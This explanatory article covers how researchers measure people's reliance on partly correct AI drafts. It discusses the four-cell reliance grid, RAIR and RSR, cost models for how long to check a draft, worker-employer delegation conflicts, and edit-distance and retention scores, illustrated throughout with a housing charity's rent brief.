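# Relying on partly correct AI drafts: how accepting, repairing and discarding them is scored and studied

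## What reliance means when an AI draft is partly right

Reliance on AI is people's use of an AI system's output in work they remain responsible for. Researchers first studied it through advice, where a system recommends an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, more often produce a draft, such as a memo, a summary or part of a program. A draft can be mostly right but wrong in a few places, and the person who receives it usually keeps some of it and changes the rest. For a draft, overreliance means keeping AI content that the person should have changed or discarded. Underreliance means changing, redoing or discarding content that the person should have kept.

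Suppose an analyst at a housing charity asks a chatbot for a one-page brief on local rents. Eight of the brief's ten figures are right, but one average rent comes from the wrong year and one total does not match the column above it. The analyst adds up the column and corrects the total, but she misses the old rent and sends the brief to her director. She kept nine of the ten figures, eight of them correct, and fixed one of the two errors. The other error remains in the finished brief (a residual error), so she relied too much on the draft in at least one place, but the standard measures give little help in working out how much.

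### Behaviour and attitude

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, follow older research on automation and treat reliance as an action that an observer can record, and trust as an attitude. People can therefore rely on advice without trusting its source. A client who distrusts a bank adviser, for example, may still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. The analyst may think poorly of chatbots and still send the page because the meeting starts in ten minutes.

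Questionnaires are a weak substitute for a record of what people did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found only a moderate correlation (r = 0.425) between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice. Self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### The four-cell grid

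Most definitions start from a grid that crosses the correctness of the output with the person's response.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI output correct | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI output incorrect | Overreliance | Appropriate non-reliance |

In *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, Liao defines overreliance as the probability that a person agrees with the AI given that the AI is incorrect, and underreliance as the probability that the person disagrees given that it is correct.

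Several measures record only the AI's influence on a person's answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Agreement is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's, including those in which the person would have given that answer anyway. Switch fraction excludes those matches by counting only the cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI. It is the share of these in which they switched to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, weight of advice is how far the person moved toward the AI's estimate, as a fraction of the distance between that estimate and their own first one. Someone who guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 50 has moved half the distance, which gives a weight of 0.5.

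Schemmer and colleagues put correctness back in. Their participants answer once alone and once more after seeing the advice, and two ratios describe what happened in between, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\sum_i \text{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \text{CA}_i}\qquad\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_i \text{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \text{IA}_i}$$

CA is 1 when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and CAIR is also 1 if the person then ended up right. IA is 1 when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and CSR is also 1 if the person stayed right. A perfect score is 1 on both ratios.

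In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, on a set chosen so that the AI was wrong half the time. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. This means that people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice in 29.6% of cases, and from a correct answer to wrong advice in 28.1%. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates look much more like a general reluctance to switch. When the system also highlighted the words that had influenced it, the two rates differed somewhat more, at 38.9% for correct advice and 30.6% for wrong advice.

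*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as only the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separately calculates the loss from failing to tell one case from another. Under this definition, two analysts who each keep eight figures out of ten have the same rate of reliance, even if one discarded the two wrong figures and the other discarded two correct ones.

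### What goes wrong with a draft

All of these measures require a moment at which the person decides. The analyst has no such moment, because she may ask for a shorter version, question one number, paste the page into a document and go on editing the next morning. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an LLM also influences framing and wording along the way, which makes the person's contribution hard to separate from the system's. RAIR and RSR are the hardest to apply, because both need an answer that the person gave before seeing the AI's, and the analyst did not know any rent figures beforehand. A researcher could make her write her own brief first, but then the draft would save her no work, and her brief would rarely contain the same ten figures as the AI's.

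The grid also requires a known answer, which exists for rents but may not exist for the recommendation in the brief's last paragraph. In Liao's example of a cover letter written by an LLM, the applicant wants persuasiveness, the employer wants factual accuracy and rival applicants want fairness. Students' essays raise the same difficulty because the quality of a jointly written text remains open to judgement, as *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) observes.

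Another assumption is that the output is one thing, either right or wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu already doubted this for generative systems in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis. Taken as a whole, the brief belongs in the bottom row of the grid because it contained errors. The analyst's score then depends on how her edits are coded. She overrelied if a light edit counts as acceptance, but showed appropriate non-reliance if any edit counts as rejection.

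The grid works again if one applies it to each figure separately. She kept one of the two wrong figures, an overreliance rate of 50%, and changed none of the eight correct ones, an underreliance rate of zero. That seems a fair description of what she did. But someone has to decide what counts as one unit, the smallest part of a draft that gets its own score. If three later percentages were calculated from the old rent, the draft contains one error or four, depending on that decision. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people rely on drafts at several levels at once, accepting the general direction of a text while doubting a particular claim in it.

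*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) defines underreliance as needlessly correcting or doubting error-free output, and overreliance as failing to detect the errors in faulty output. These definitions shift attention from accepting output to correcting it, though each output still counts as either error-free or faulty.

### Proposed replacements

Ibrahim and colleagues match the features of LLMs that defeat the older measures with candidates to replace them.

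| Feature of LLM use | Proposed measures | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Many turns of conversation | Adoption over the session; influence of each turn | Logs and transcripts |
| Complex, partly correct output | Edit distance; similarity of meaning at several levels; acceptance of each component | Text before and after editing |
| Many kinds of task | Outcomes; completion of goals specific to the field | Task records, delayed follow-up |
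| No ground truth | Achievement of the user's goal; well-being; later behaviour | Surveys, tracking over time |
| Fluent, persuasive text | Rate of reliance compared with actual correctness; checking behaviour | Controlled studies with errors planted on purpose |

For the rent brief, the second row of the table matters most. Edit distance, a count of the changes between two texts, measures how much of the draft survived, but not whether that part was right. Recording whether each component was accepted comes closer, but each component must still be judged right or wrong. Only the last row, which uses planted errors, takes correctness into account. Ibrahim and colleagues give no formula that combines acceptance and correctness.

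Ibrahim and colleagues define appropriate reliance by outcomes. Reliance is appropriate if the person relied on the LLM and achieved the desired outcome, and it is overreliance if they relied on it and did not. Underreliance is failing without the LLM when only relying on it would have brought success. This definition is appealing for career advice or emotional support, where no answer key exists, and Ibrahim and colleagues accept that ground truth can still be used for factual questions. But many drafts mix facts with judgement, so it is worth trying the definition on the brief.

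In the first case, a colleague of the analyst forwards the same draft unread. The director happens to quote only two of the correct figures, and the charity gets its grant. Under the outcome definition, the colleague relied on the draft appropriately. The next month he forwards another draft unread, and the director repeats a wrong rent figure from it at a public meeting. Under the same definition he has now overrelied, although he did the same thing both times. Ibrahim and colleagues ask researchers to wait days or weeks to measure some outcomes, which would expose some of this luck, but only if the errors cause harm in that time.

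The analyst's one repair also makes no difference under this definition. If the old rent causes trouble, she gets the same verdict as the colleague who read nothing, and if it doesn't, she gets the same verdict as someone who corrected both errors. A third person who throws away a nearly perfect draft, spends the afternoon writing a new one and gets the grant has not underrelied, because the definition requires failure for underreliance.

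Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, raised a related objection to the four-cell grid. They call its approach outcome-graded and object that nobody can apply it until the correct answer is known, and that it can give opposite verdicts on indistinguishable cases. For example, two identical loan applications may receive the same AI recommendation, but only one borrower defaults. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person relies appropriately by accepting the AI's recommendation when they can expect the AI to do better than they would. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, the person acts well by deferring to the AI when unsure, even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

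Grading the strategy deals with the lucky colleague. If he had reason to think that a minute spent checking the rent statistics would give a more accurate figure than the chatbot's memory, forwarding the page unread was a poor strategy in both months. Passi and colleagues go further and recommend strategy-grading as the answer to partly correct output, which claims too much. Fok and Weld consider a single recommendation that a person accepts or rejects. A chatbot may well write a better brief than the analyst overall but be worse than she is at finding last year's rent, so the two have to be compared figure by figure, and few users know a system's error rate in that much detail.

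### How common the binary measures still are

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on human–AI decision-making. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 13 reported a rate of overreliance. Ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR, while agreement, switch fraction and underreliance appeared in eight each. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22. Because the review included only studies of decisions, these counts show what is normal in advice experiments but not how researchers score drafts. Raees and Papangelis describe measures for generative output as highly underexplored.

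Schemmer and colleagues also exclude cases in which the person and the AI both start out wrong and the person ends up right, because they class these as collaboration. The older grid counts them as appropriate reliance, and a rival scheme counts them as "beneficial under-reliance". Excluding them leaves a gap, because someone who had the wrong rent in mind, read another wrong rent in the draft and then looked up the right one has done what one hopes a user of drafts will do.

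Later work still separates correct advice from incorrect advice, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does in its trials. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of overreliance for mainly using multiple-choice questions with one right answer.

### Accept, repair, redo, discard

Liao describes reliance as a range instead of a choice between accepting and rejecting. A person can adopt the output completely, adopt some of it and edit it, take only a theme from it, or reject it completely. For scoring, four actions cover most of this range. A person can accept a unit of the draft as it stands, repair it, redo it from scratch, or discard it without a replacement, and each of these actions can go wrong in two ways.

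| Action | One way to go wrong | Another way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | A wrong unit stays in | Every unit is right, but something necessary is missing and nobody adds it |
| Repair | The person changes a unit that was already correct (a needless change) | The unit was wrong, and so is the new version |
| Redo | The draft's version was good enough | The new version contains fresh errors, or repeats the draft's |
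| Discard | The finished work needed the unit | The unit was wrong, but it needed correcting, and its removal leaves a gap |

Both failures of acceptance are overreliance. Changing, redoing or discarding good content is underreliance. The remaining three failures are neither, because the person was right not to keep the unit but then handled it badly. In an example from Fok and Weld, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right 10% of the time, and both can tell perfectly when it is right. When it is wrong, they answer for themselves, Avery with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. Avery finishes at 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake at 55%, even though they rely on the AI equally well. A measure of reliance alone would therefore miss most of what separates a good repairer from a bad one.

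Whether someone accepts or modifies a suggestion also does not show how good their judgement was. In *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), students who modified AI suggestions often kept large parts of them and made changes mainly to suit an audience or an assignment, while some who accepted suggestions gave explicit reasons. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) reports that 92.8% of the AI-inserted characters in its writing data survived into the final text, but acknowledges that writers who chose good suggestions after some thought would also produce such retention.

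Another difficulty is that conversation logs can miss edits users make elsewhere. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, sorts users' responses into direct use, understanding, adapting, critique and rejection. Direct use includes people who appear to copy the output without a follow-up question or edit. If the analyst had copied her brief into a word processor and corrected the total there, the study would probably have put her in that category, along with the colleague who never read his.

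## When to accept, repair or redo a draft: cost models

Anyone who receives an AI draft has to decide how long to look for errors before passing it on. The best choice depends on how likely the draft is to be wrong, how quickly the person would find an error, and how much trouble a missed one would cause later. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) combines these quantities in a model small enough to work through by hand.

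Lijo, an independent researcher who works on AI software, wrote the paper with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, and it has not been peer reviewed. This matters little for the model itself, because each proof takes a few lines and anyone can check the algebra. But the proofs don't show whether people behave as the model assumes.

### How long to check

A draft contains an error with probability q, and a person checks the draft for V minutes. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Lijo takes this formula from a 1946 US Navy report on searching for targets at sea. With κ = 5, the person finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes of checking and 63% of the remaining errors in the next five.

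An error that the person finds costs R minutes to repair, whether they fix it, prompt the chatbot again or redo the work. An error that they miss stays in the finished work and costs c minutes later, where c is larger than R and the minutes often belong to someone else. Leaving aside the time for prompting and waiting, the expected cost of a draft is

$$J(V)=V+q\left[(1-e^{-V/\kappa})R+e^{-V/\kappa}c\right]=V+qR+q(c-R)\,e^{-V/\kappa}$$

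One more minute of checking costs one minute and reduces the last term. The best moment to stop is when the two balance, which means setting the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{q(c-R)}{\kappa}\,e^{-V/\kappa}=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad V^*=\kappa\ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger},\qquad q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

If q is at or below the threshold q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile, and the person should accept the draft unchecked. Above the threshold, the chance that an error remains after checking is q e^(−V*/κ), which equals q† whatever the value of q. A worse draft gets more checking, but the person always stops at the same remaining risk, because another minute of checking is no longer worth the time.

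Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| | Draft wrong 10% of the time | Draft wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best checking time | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Share of errors found | 92% | 15% |
| Finished work still wrong | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| Expected cost with the best checking | 18.3 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
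| Expected cost with no checking | 60 minutes | 6.0 minutes |

The better draft saves 11.5 minutes of checking but leaves the finished work with the same error rate. The person stops checking only when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and below that rate any further improvement in the drafts also improves the finished work. At 1%, checking saves only about four seconds per draft.

To stop checking safely, though, a user has to know q. Lijo calculates that a user would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold in this example. Few people who have stopped checking their chatbot's output have probably audited nearly that many.

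In this model, using the draft takes 18.3 minutes plus prompting time at an error rate of 10%, so someone who could write the same page correctly in 15 minutes would finish sooner without it. For longer tasks, using a draft usually saves time, but checking limits how much. If a brief takes 90 minutes by hand, and prompting and checking take 15, the draft can make the work at most six times faster, however quickly the chatbot writes.

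### Making errors cheaper to find

Above the threshold, better drafts don't reduce the number of errors left in the finished work. Higher stakes would, because a larger c makes people check longer, but raising the stakes is not a sensible remedy. Shortening κ is more useful. If it falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold drops to 0.42%, and half as many errors remain. The best checking time falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes for the 10% draft but rises from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes for the 1% draft, because more checking is now worth the time. The total cost falls in both cases.

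Fok and Weld make the same argument without the algebra. They argue that an AI system's explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer, and that explaining how the system reached the answer usually doesn't. In their main example, an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the person can check the answer by following it. A drawing of 90% of the path would probably still help. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, however, a path to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, and Fok and Weld expect people to benefit only from seeing the shortest path to each.

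Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments as evidence. In the five where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better, and in the remaining three it did better even without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the studies' results had been published.

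For the housing analyst's brief, a short κ means that each rent links to the right row of the official table. A paragraph on how the chatbot chose its sources would lengthen the brief without making the rents any easier for her to check.

### The price of misplaced trust

So far the person has known how often drafts are wrong. Suppose instead that they believe the error rate is m times lower than it is. They apply the same rule to q/m, which shortens their checking by κ ln m minutes. The share of finished work with an error rises from q† to mq†. Each additional error costs c − R minutes more than it would have cost if found, so together they cost (m − 1)q†(c − R), which is (m − 1)κ. Subtracting the time saved gives the net loss:

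$$\Delta(m)=\kappa\,(m-1-\ln m)$$

A person who believes that a draft with a 10% chance of being wrong has only a 1% chance will check it for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of their finished work will contain an error. Measured by working time alone, they save about 12 minutes per draft, but they lose 33.5 minutes once the later consequences of the errors are included.

The same formula covers under-trust, where m is below 1. Someone who believes that the 1% draft is wrong 10% of the time loses 7.0 minutes, about a fifth of the loss from over-trusting by the same factor. Under-trust wastes checking time, but this grows only with the logarithm of the mistake and is partly offset because fewer errors remain. Over-trust saves checking time, which also grows with the logarithm, but the remaining errors grow in proportion to m. The difference is slight for small misjudgements, since being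 wrong by a factor of two loses 1.5 minutes with over-trust and 1.0 with under-trust.

Lijo concludes that it is better to trust a model too little than too much. This holds when drafts are often wrong, but not when they are nearly good enough to accept unchecked, because the formula for over-trust applies only while the person still checks something. Someone who over-trusts the 1% draft by a factor of ten stops checking altogether and loses about four seconds, while someone who under-trusts it loses seven minutes.

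### Which results survive

Lijo assumes at most one error per draft, which fits poorly with drafts that are right in most places and wrong in several. The algebra still works, with q as the expected number of errors, if the person finds each error independently and the later costs add up. Under the same costs, a brief with two expected errors would justify 27 minutes of checking. In practice, detection is less independent, since an analyst who notices the wrong year in one rent will check the year in all the others.

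The assumption that repairs always succeed matters more. Suppose that one repair in ten fails and leaves an error that loses the full 600 minutes. Finding an error then saves less time on average, and the threshold rises to 0.94%. Failed repairs add to the errors that the person missed, and worse drafts have more failed repairs. The 10% draft now leaves an error in 1.85% of finished work, compared with 0.95% for the 1% draft. The rate of residual errors therefore stays constant across drafts only if people successfully repair every error they find.

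False alarms affect the model less. In Lijo's analysis, someone who mistakes a correct figure for a wrong one wastes repair time but leaves the number of residual errors unchanged. He doesn't consider changes that make a correct figure wrong. If those are common, longer checking could make the work worse.

The exact formulas also depend on the exponential detection curve. When Lijo tried two other curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of q, and the residual error rate drifted. Letting the person stop at the first error they find has a smaller effect, giving a residual rate of 0.84% for drafts wrong 2% of the time and 0.60% for drafts wrong 30% of the time.

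Checking a short list of figures departs further from the exponential curve, because a person can finish the list. Suppose the brief has ten figures, each takes 1.5 minutes to look up, and looking up a wrong figure always exposes the error. Every minute of checking is then equally productive, so the best policy is to check all ten or none. Checking all ten takes 15 minutes and is worthwhile if the draft is wrong more than 2.5% of the time (15/590). A sensible person therefore checks all of a draft that is wrong 10% of the time and leaves no errors, but accepts a draft that is wrong 1% of the time unchecked and leaves an error in 1% of cases, so the better draft leads to slightly worse work. An AI reviewer in Lijo's own test also mostly checked everything or nothing.

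For any detection curve, people who believe that errors are rarer never check longer, so over-trust never slows the work or reduces the errors left in it. This holds even when some repairs fail, as long as finding an error is still worth the effort.

### When someone else pays for the error

Lijo's sensible user counts all the time lost to a remaining error, including other people's, but an employee may not. If an error takes 600 minutes of the charity's time but only 60 of them are the analyst's, her own threshold is 5/50, or 10%. She accepts the draft with a 10% chance of error without reading it, although she knows how often such drafts are wrong. This looks like over-trust to her director, but telling her the true error rate would not change her decision.

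Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build their model on this difference between worker and employer. The worker chooses whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to put into verifying the result. If verification finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. Let C be the worker's effort for doing the task by hand, p_w and p_a the chances that the worker and the AI get it right, and B what the worker gains from success plus what failure would cost them. Compared with working by hand, delegating without verification then gives the worker

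$$C-B\,(p_w-p_a)$$

The employer makes the same comparison but attaches a larger B to success and counts only part of the worker's effort. In one example, where nobody is biased or misinformed, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. B is 14 for the worker and 26 for the employer, who counts 30% of the effort. A worker with C = 2 gains 0.6 by delegating, while the employer loses 2.0. If this worker is poor at finding errors, verification isn't worth the effort either, so they pass on whatever the AI produces.

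The best choice in this model is always to work by hand, delegate without verification, or delegate with verification. Workers switch abruptly between these options because the benefit of delegating rises linearly with the amount delegated, so if delegating some of the work is worthwhile, delegating all of it is better. A small change in ability can therefore make a worker suddenly stop verifying. Huang and colleagues show that an extra cost for heavy delegation smooths the switch between working by hand and delegating but does not remove the conflict between worker and employer.

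A more accurate AI can make things worse for the employer, too. In the example above, a worker with C = 1 who is poor at verification does the task by hand, because delegating would leave them 0.4 worse off. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, delegating leaves them 0.3 better off, so they switch, and the employer ends up 1.0 worse off than before. Huang and colleagues presented this at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as a challenge to the expectation that cheaper execution always improves a worker's output.

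The model is less useful for studying repair. In its basic form, a worker who finds an error gets no benefit from the correct parts of the draft. One extension lets correction take less effort than a full redo, and the overall pattern stays the same, but in the plotted case correction still takes 80% of the effort of doing the task by hand. Correcting one figure in a ten-figure brief would take far less. Another extension replaces success or failure with an average quality score, which can account for partly correct work but doesn't show which parts a worker should keep.

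Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone matched them on 36.8%. Average time per case fell by about a third with the AI. From these figures they infer that the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors and would have done better without it. They offer this as an illustration, not a test of the model. A reading counted as a success only if all 14 findings matched, so a clinician who corrected three wrong findings but missed a fourth got no credit.

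### Relying too often, or on the wrong parts

In both models, the person decides how much effort to spend on a draft. They can misjudge that amount, or get it right and still keep the wrong parts. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these two problems by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

Suppose the analyst has looked up ten figures herself and disagrees with the chatbot on all of them. The chatbot is right on six and she is right on the other four. The baseline, always following the chatbot, would give six correct figures. An ideal decision-maker would get all ten if the information the analyst has were enough to tell who is right on each figure. The analyst follows the chatbot on eight figures, five of which are right, and uses her own for the other two, one of which is right. She gets six correct figures in total,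 the same as the baseline.

An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the chatbot eight times would take its six correct figures and two of its wrong ones, and use the analyst's version of the other two, for eight correct figures in total. The drop from ten to eight is the reliance loss, which comes from following the chatbot too often. The drop from eight to the analyst's six is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong figures. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the ideal and the baseline, here four, so each loss is 50%. Together the losses equal the whole gap, so the analyst did no better than someone who copied all the chatbot's figures without looking.

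The distinction affects which remedy would help. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues blamed over-reliance for the failure of explanations to help. In the re-analysis, however, the reliance loss was very small and nearly all the loss came from poor discrimination. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little. The main benchmark can inflate the discrimination loss, because its ideal decision-maker learns from the same cases used for scoring, but Guo and colleagues report that a stricter benchmark supported the same conclusions.

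Another of their re-analyses points to a design problem in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it beat the participants' results in every condition, and even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' answers. Such a study can hardly show people adding anything to the AI's work.

The framework covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, which is a serious gap when it is applied to drafts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this in part, noting that where answers lie on a continuous scale, people are likely to settle on something different from both. An edited paragraph is usually a third version too. The framework therefore suits figures and other units that have a clear alternative, but it does not score a repair that combines the two answers.

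### Break-even error cost

Outside an experiment, a manager rarely knows q or κ. They can still time the work and have someone audit the results. Lijo combines these two measurements into the break-even error cost, the later cost of one residual error above which the time saved by using drafts no longer pays:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\text{minutes saved per task}}{\text{increase in the share of finished work with an error}}$$

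Suppose the housing charity takes 60 minutes to write a brief without a chatbot and 40 with one, including checking and repairs. An auditor who doesn't know which briefs were assisted finds an error in 4 of 100 unassisted briefs and in 8 of 100 assisted ones. Over a hundred briefs, the chatbot saves the charity 2,000 minutes but leads it to send out four more briefs with an error, so the two methods break even if each error takes 500 minutes to put right. The chatbot is worth using if a wrong rent usually means a phone call and a corrected page, but not if it means repeating a week's work on a grant application.

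Health economists use the same kind of ratio to compare the price of a treatment with its benefit. No ratio is needed when drafts speed up work without adding errors. When drafts slow work down but reduce errors, the rule reverses, and they are worth using only if an error costs more than the break-even figure.

The ratio sensibly leaves the choice of c to whoever knows the stakes, but it is unstable when the difference in errors is small. Four extra errors in a hundred briefs could easily be due to chance. If the true difference were two, the break-even cost would double to 1,000 minutes, and if it were zero, there would be no break-even cost. Lijo's definition also records only whether the finished work contains an error, so a brief with one wrong rent counts the same as a brief with five.

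## Scoring the whole output: acceptance, edit distance and graded ratings

To calculate a break-even error cost, someone has to audit the finished work. It takes much less work to record how much of a draft people kept, or to ask them how useful it was, and many studies score a whole draft with a single number of this kind.

### Acceptance rate

Acceptance rate is the share of AI suggestions, or of the units in a draft, that people keep. The analyst kept nine of the ten figures in her rent brief, a rate of 90%, but only eight were right, so the ideal rate was 80%. She could also have reached 80% by keeping one wrong figure and discarding a right one.

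The ideal acceptance rate also depends on the draft, and a higher rate can come from better drafts or less careful readers. *Making AI Drafts Count* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. It defined the acceptance rate for each clip of narration as the percentage of editors who left it unchanged. Among clips that at least one editor left unchanged, the median rate was 80.0% for drafts written with detailed guidelines and 57.1% for drafts from a bare prompt. Better drafts probably explain most of that difference, but 12 of 13 editors also left in an instruction to turn a sheet of paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90.

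People may also accept a suggestion in order to edit it. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022), programmers rated generated code, and the top rating for usefulness meant that they would definitely accept the code as a starting point. A log that records only acceptance doesn't distinguish programmers who plan to edit the code from those who never look at it again. Ibrahim and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a user agrees with an LLM's argument but doesn't follow the recommendation it supports.

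"Acceptance" has another meaning in research on code. The review *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) includes a study that measured acceptance rates on 2,033 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises. LeetCode accepts code that passes its tests, whether or not a programmer would want to use it.

### Edit distance and similarity of meaning

Edit distance takes account of changes that people make after accepting a draft. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity score, where 1 means that the texts are identical:

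$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{lev}(\text{draft},\text{final})}{\max(\text{length of draft},\text{length of final})}$$

Machine translation researchers have long used edit rates of this kind to estimate how much work a translation still needs. When a person edits a draft, the same formula measures how much of the draft's wording they kept.

Suppose the rent brief contains the sentence "Rents rose by 3% last year", but the true figure is 8%. The analyst changes the 3 to an 8. Her colleague expands the sentence but leaves the 3% unchanged.

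| Final sentence | Characters changed | Similarity to draft | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents rose by 8% last year. | 1 of 27 | 0.96 | Right |
| Rents in the borough rose by about 3% over the last year. | 30 of 57 | 0.47 | Wrong |

If high similarity is a sign of overreliance, the analyst overrelied and her colleague did not, which is the wrong way round.

Semantic similarity is meant to ignore such differences in wording. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The colleague's sentence would probably get a high score, which is an improvement. But the analyst's sentence probably would too, because a sentence about rents rising by 8% has nearly the same subject and structure as one about rents rising by 3%. Scoring each sentence separately, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, would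 show where the analyst made a change, but not that the change was a repair.

### How much similarity the AI causes

Two people who write about the same thing will produce similar texts even if neither has read the other's. To find out how much similarity the AI adds, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* used a baseline that most studies of edited drafts lack. Its 47 online participants read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. Welzel and Vincent then compared every text with the suggestion for its task, whether or not the writer had seen that suggestion.

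They used four measures. Word overlap (the Jaccard coefficient) is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Structural similarity compares how the two texts use words after each word is labelled with its part of speech. Semantic similarity works as described above. For sentiment match, a program labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and the score reflects how closely the labels agree.

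| Measure | Without suggestion | With suggestion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structural similarity | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment match | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

People who had never seen the suggestion had a semantic score of 0.642, and those who had seen it scored 0.676, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the baseline, 0.676 would have looked like heavy reliance. The other differences are small too, and Welzel and Vincent treat their tests as exploratory because they ran several related ones.

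Most of the increase came from the analytical task, where the suggestion was a complete answer. In the creative task, where it was a list of points to cover, only sentiment match rose clearly. Yet 22 of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion were doing the creative task. More of the 37 said it had given them direction than said they had borrowed its wording. A writer who follows an outline point by point has relied on it a good deal, but the finished story will share few words with it.

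The suggestions contained no misleading content, so Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for adoption that does demonstrable harm. Their word-overlap measure would also detect factual repairs poorly, because it counts only strings of letters and ignores digits. The analyst's corrected sentence would score a perfect 1.0 against the draft, and her colleague's would score 0.5.

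Welzel and Vincent also built an editor that shows writers their similarity scores as bars while they type, and four students tried it. One described trying to push the bars down, and another concluded from the scores that they could use more of the AI's text. Writers can lower the scores by paraphrasing, without checking any claims.

### The retention score

Do and colleagues needed a measure for work in which wording is only part of the result, since an editor can also move a clip of narration or pause the video while it plays. Their Multi-Dimensional Contribution Index starts with a retention score, R, for each clip of the AI draft. R runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum of four similarities:

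$$R=0.45\,S_{\text{text}}+0.45\,S_{\text{time}}+0.05\,S_{\text{pb}}+0.05\,S_{\text{voice}}$$

$$S_{\text{text}}=0.50\,S_{\text{lex}}+0.40\,S_{\text{sem}}+0.10\,S_{\text{sty}}$$

| Term | What it compares | Share of R |
|---|---|---|
| S_lex | Characters, by normalised edit distance | 22.5% |
| S_sem | Meaning, by cosine similarity | 18% |
| S_sty | Style, such as sentence structure and choice of vocabulary | 4.5% |
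| S_time | The clip's position in the video | 45% |
| S_pb | Whether the video still plays on or pauses during the clip | 5% |
| S_voice | Whether the kind of voice is the same | 5% |

A clip that the editor deletes gets an R of 0, and a clip that the editor inserts counts as entirely human. The AI's share of the finished work is then an average weighted by the number of words, w, in each clip:

$$C_{\text{AI}}=\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}w_iR_i}{\sum_{\text{kept}}w_i+\sum_{\text{deleted}}w_i+\sum_{\text{inserted}}w_i}$$

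Kept clips include those that the editor changed, and the editor's share is 1 − C_AI. Suppose a draft has three ten-word clips, and the editor leaves two unchanged, deletes one and inserts a new ten-word clip. The AI's share is then 20/40, or 50%. If another editor later revises the published version, that person gets a share for their changes and the earlier shares shrink in proportion.

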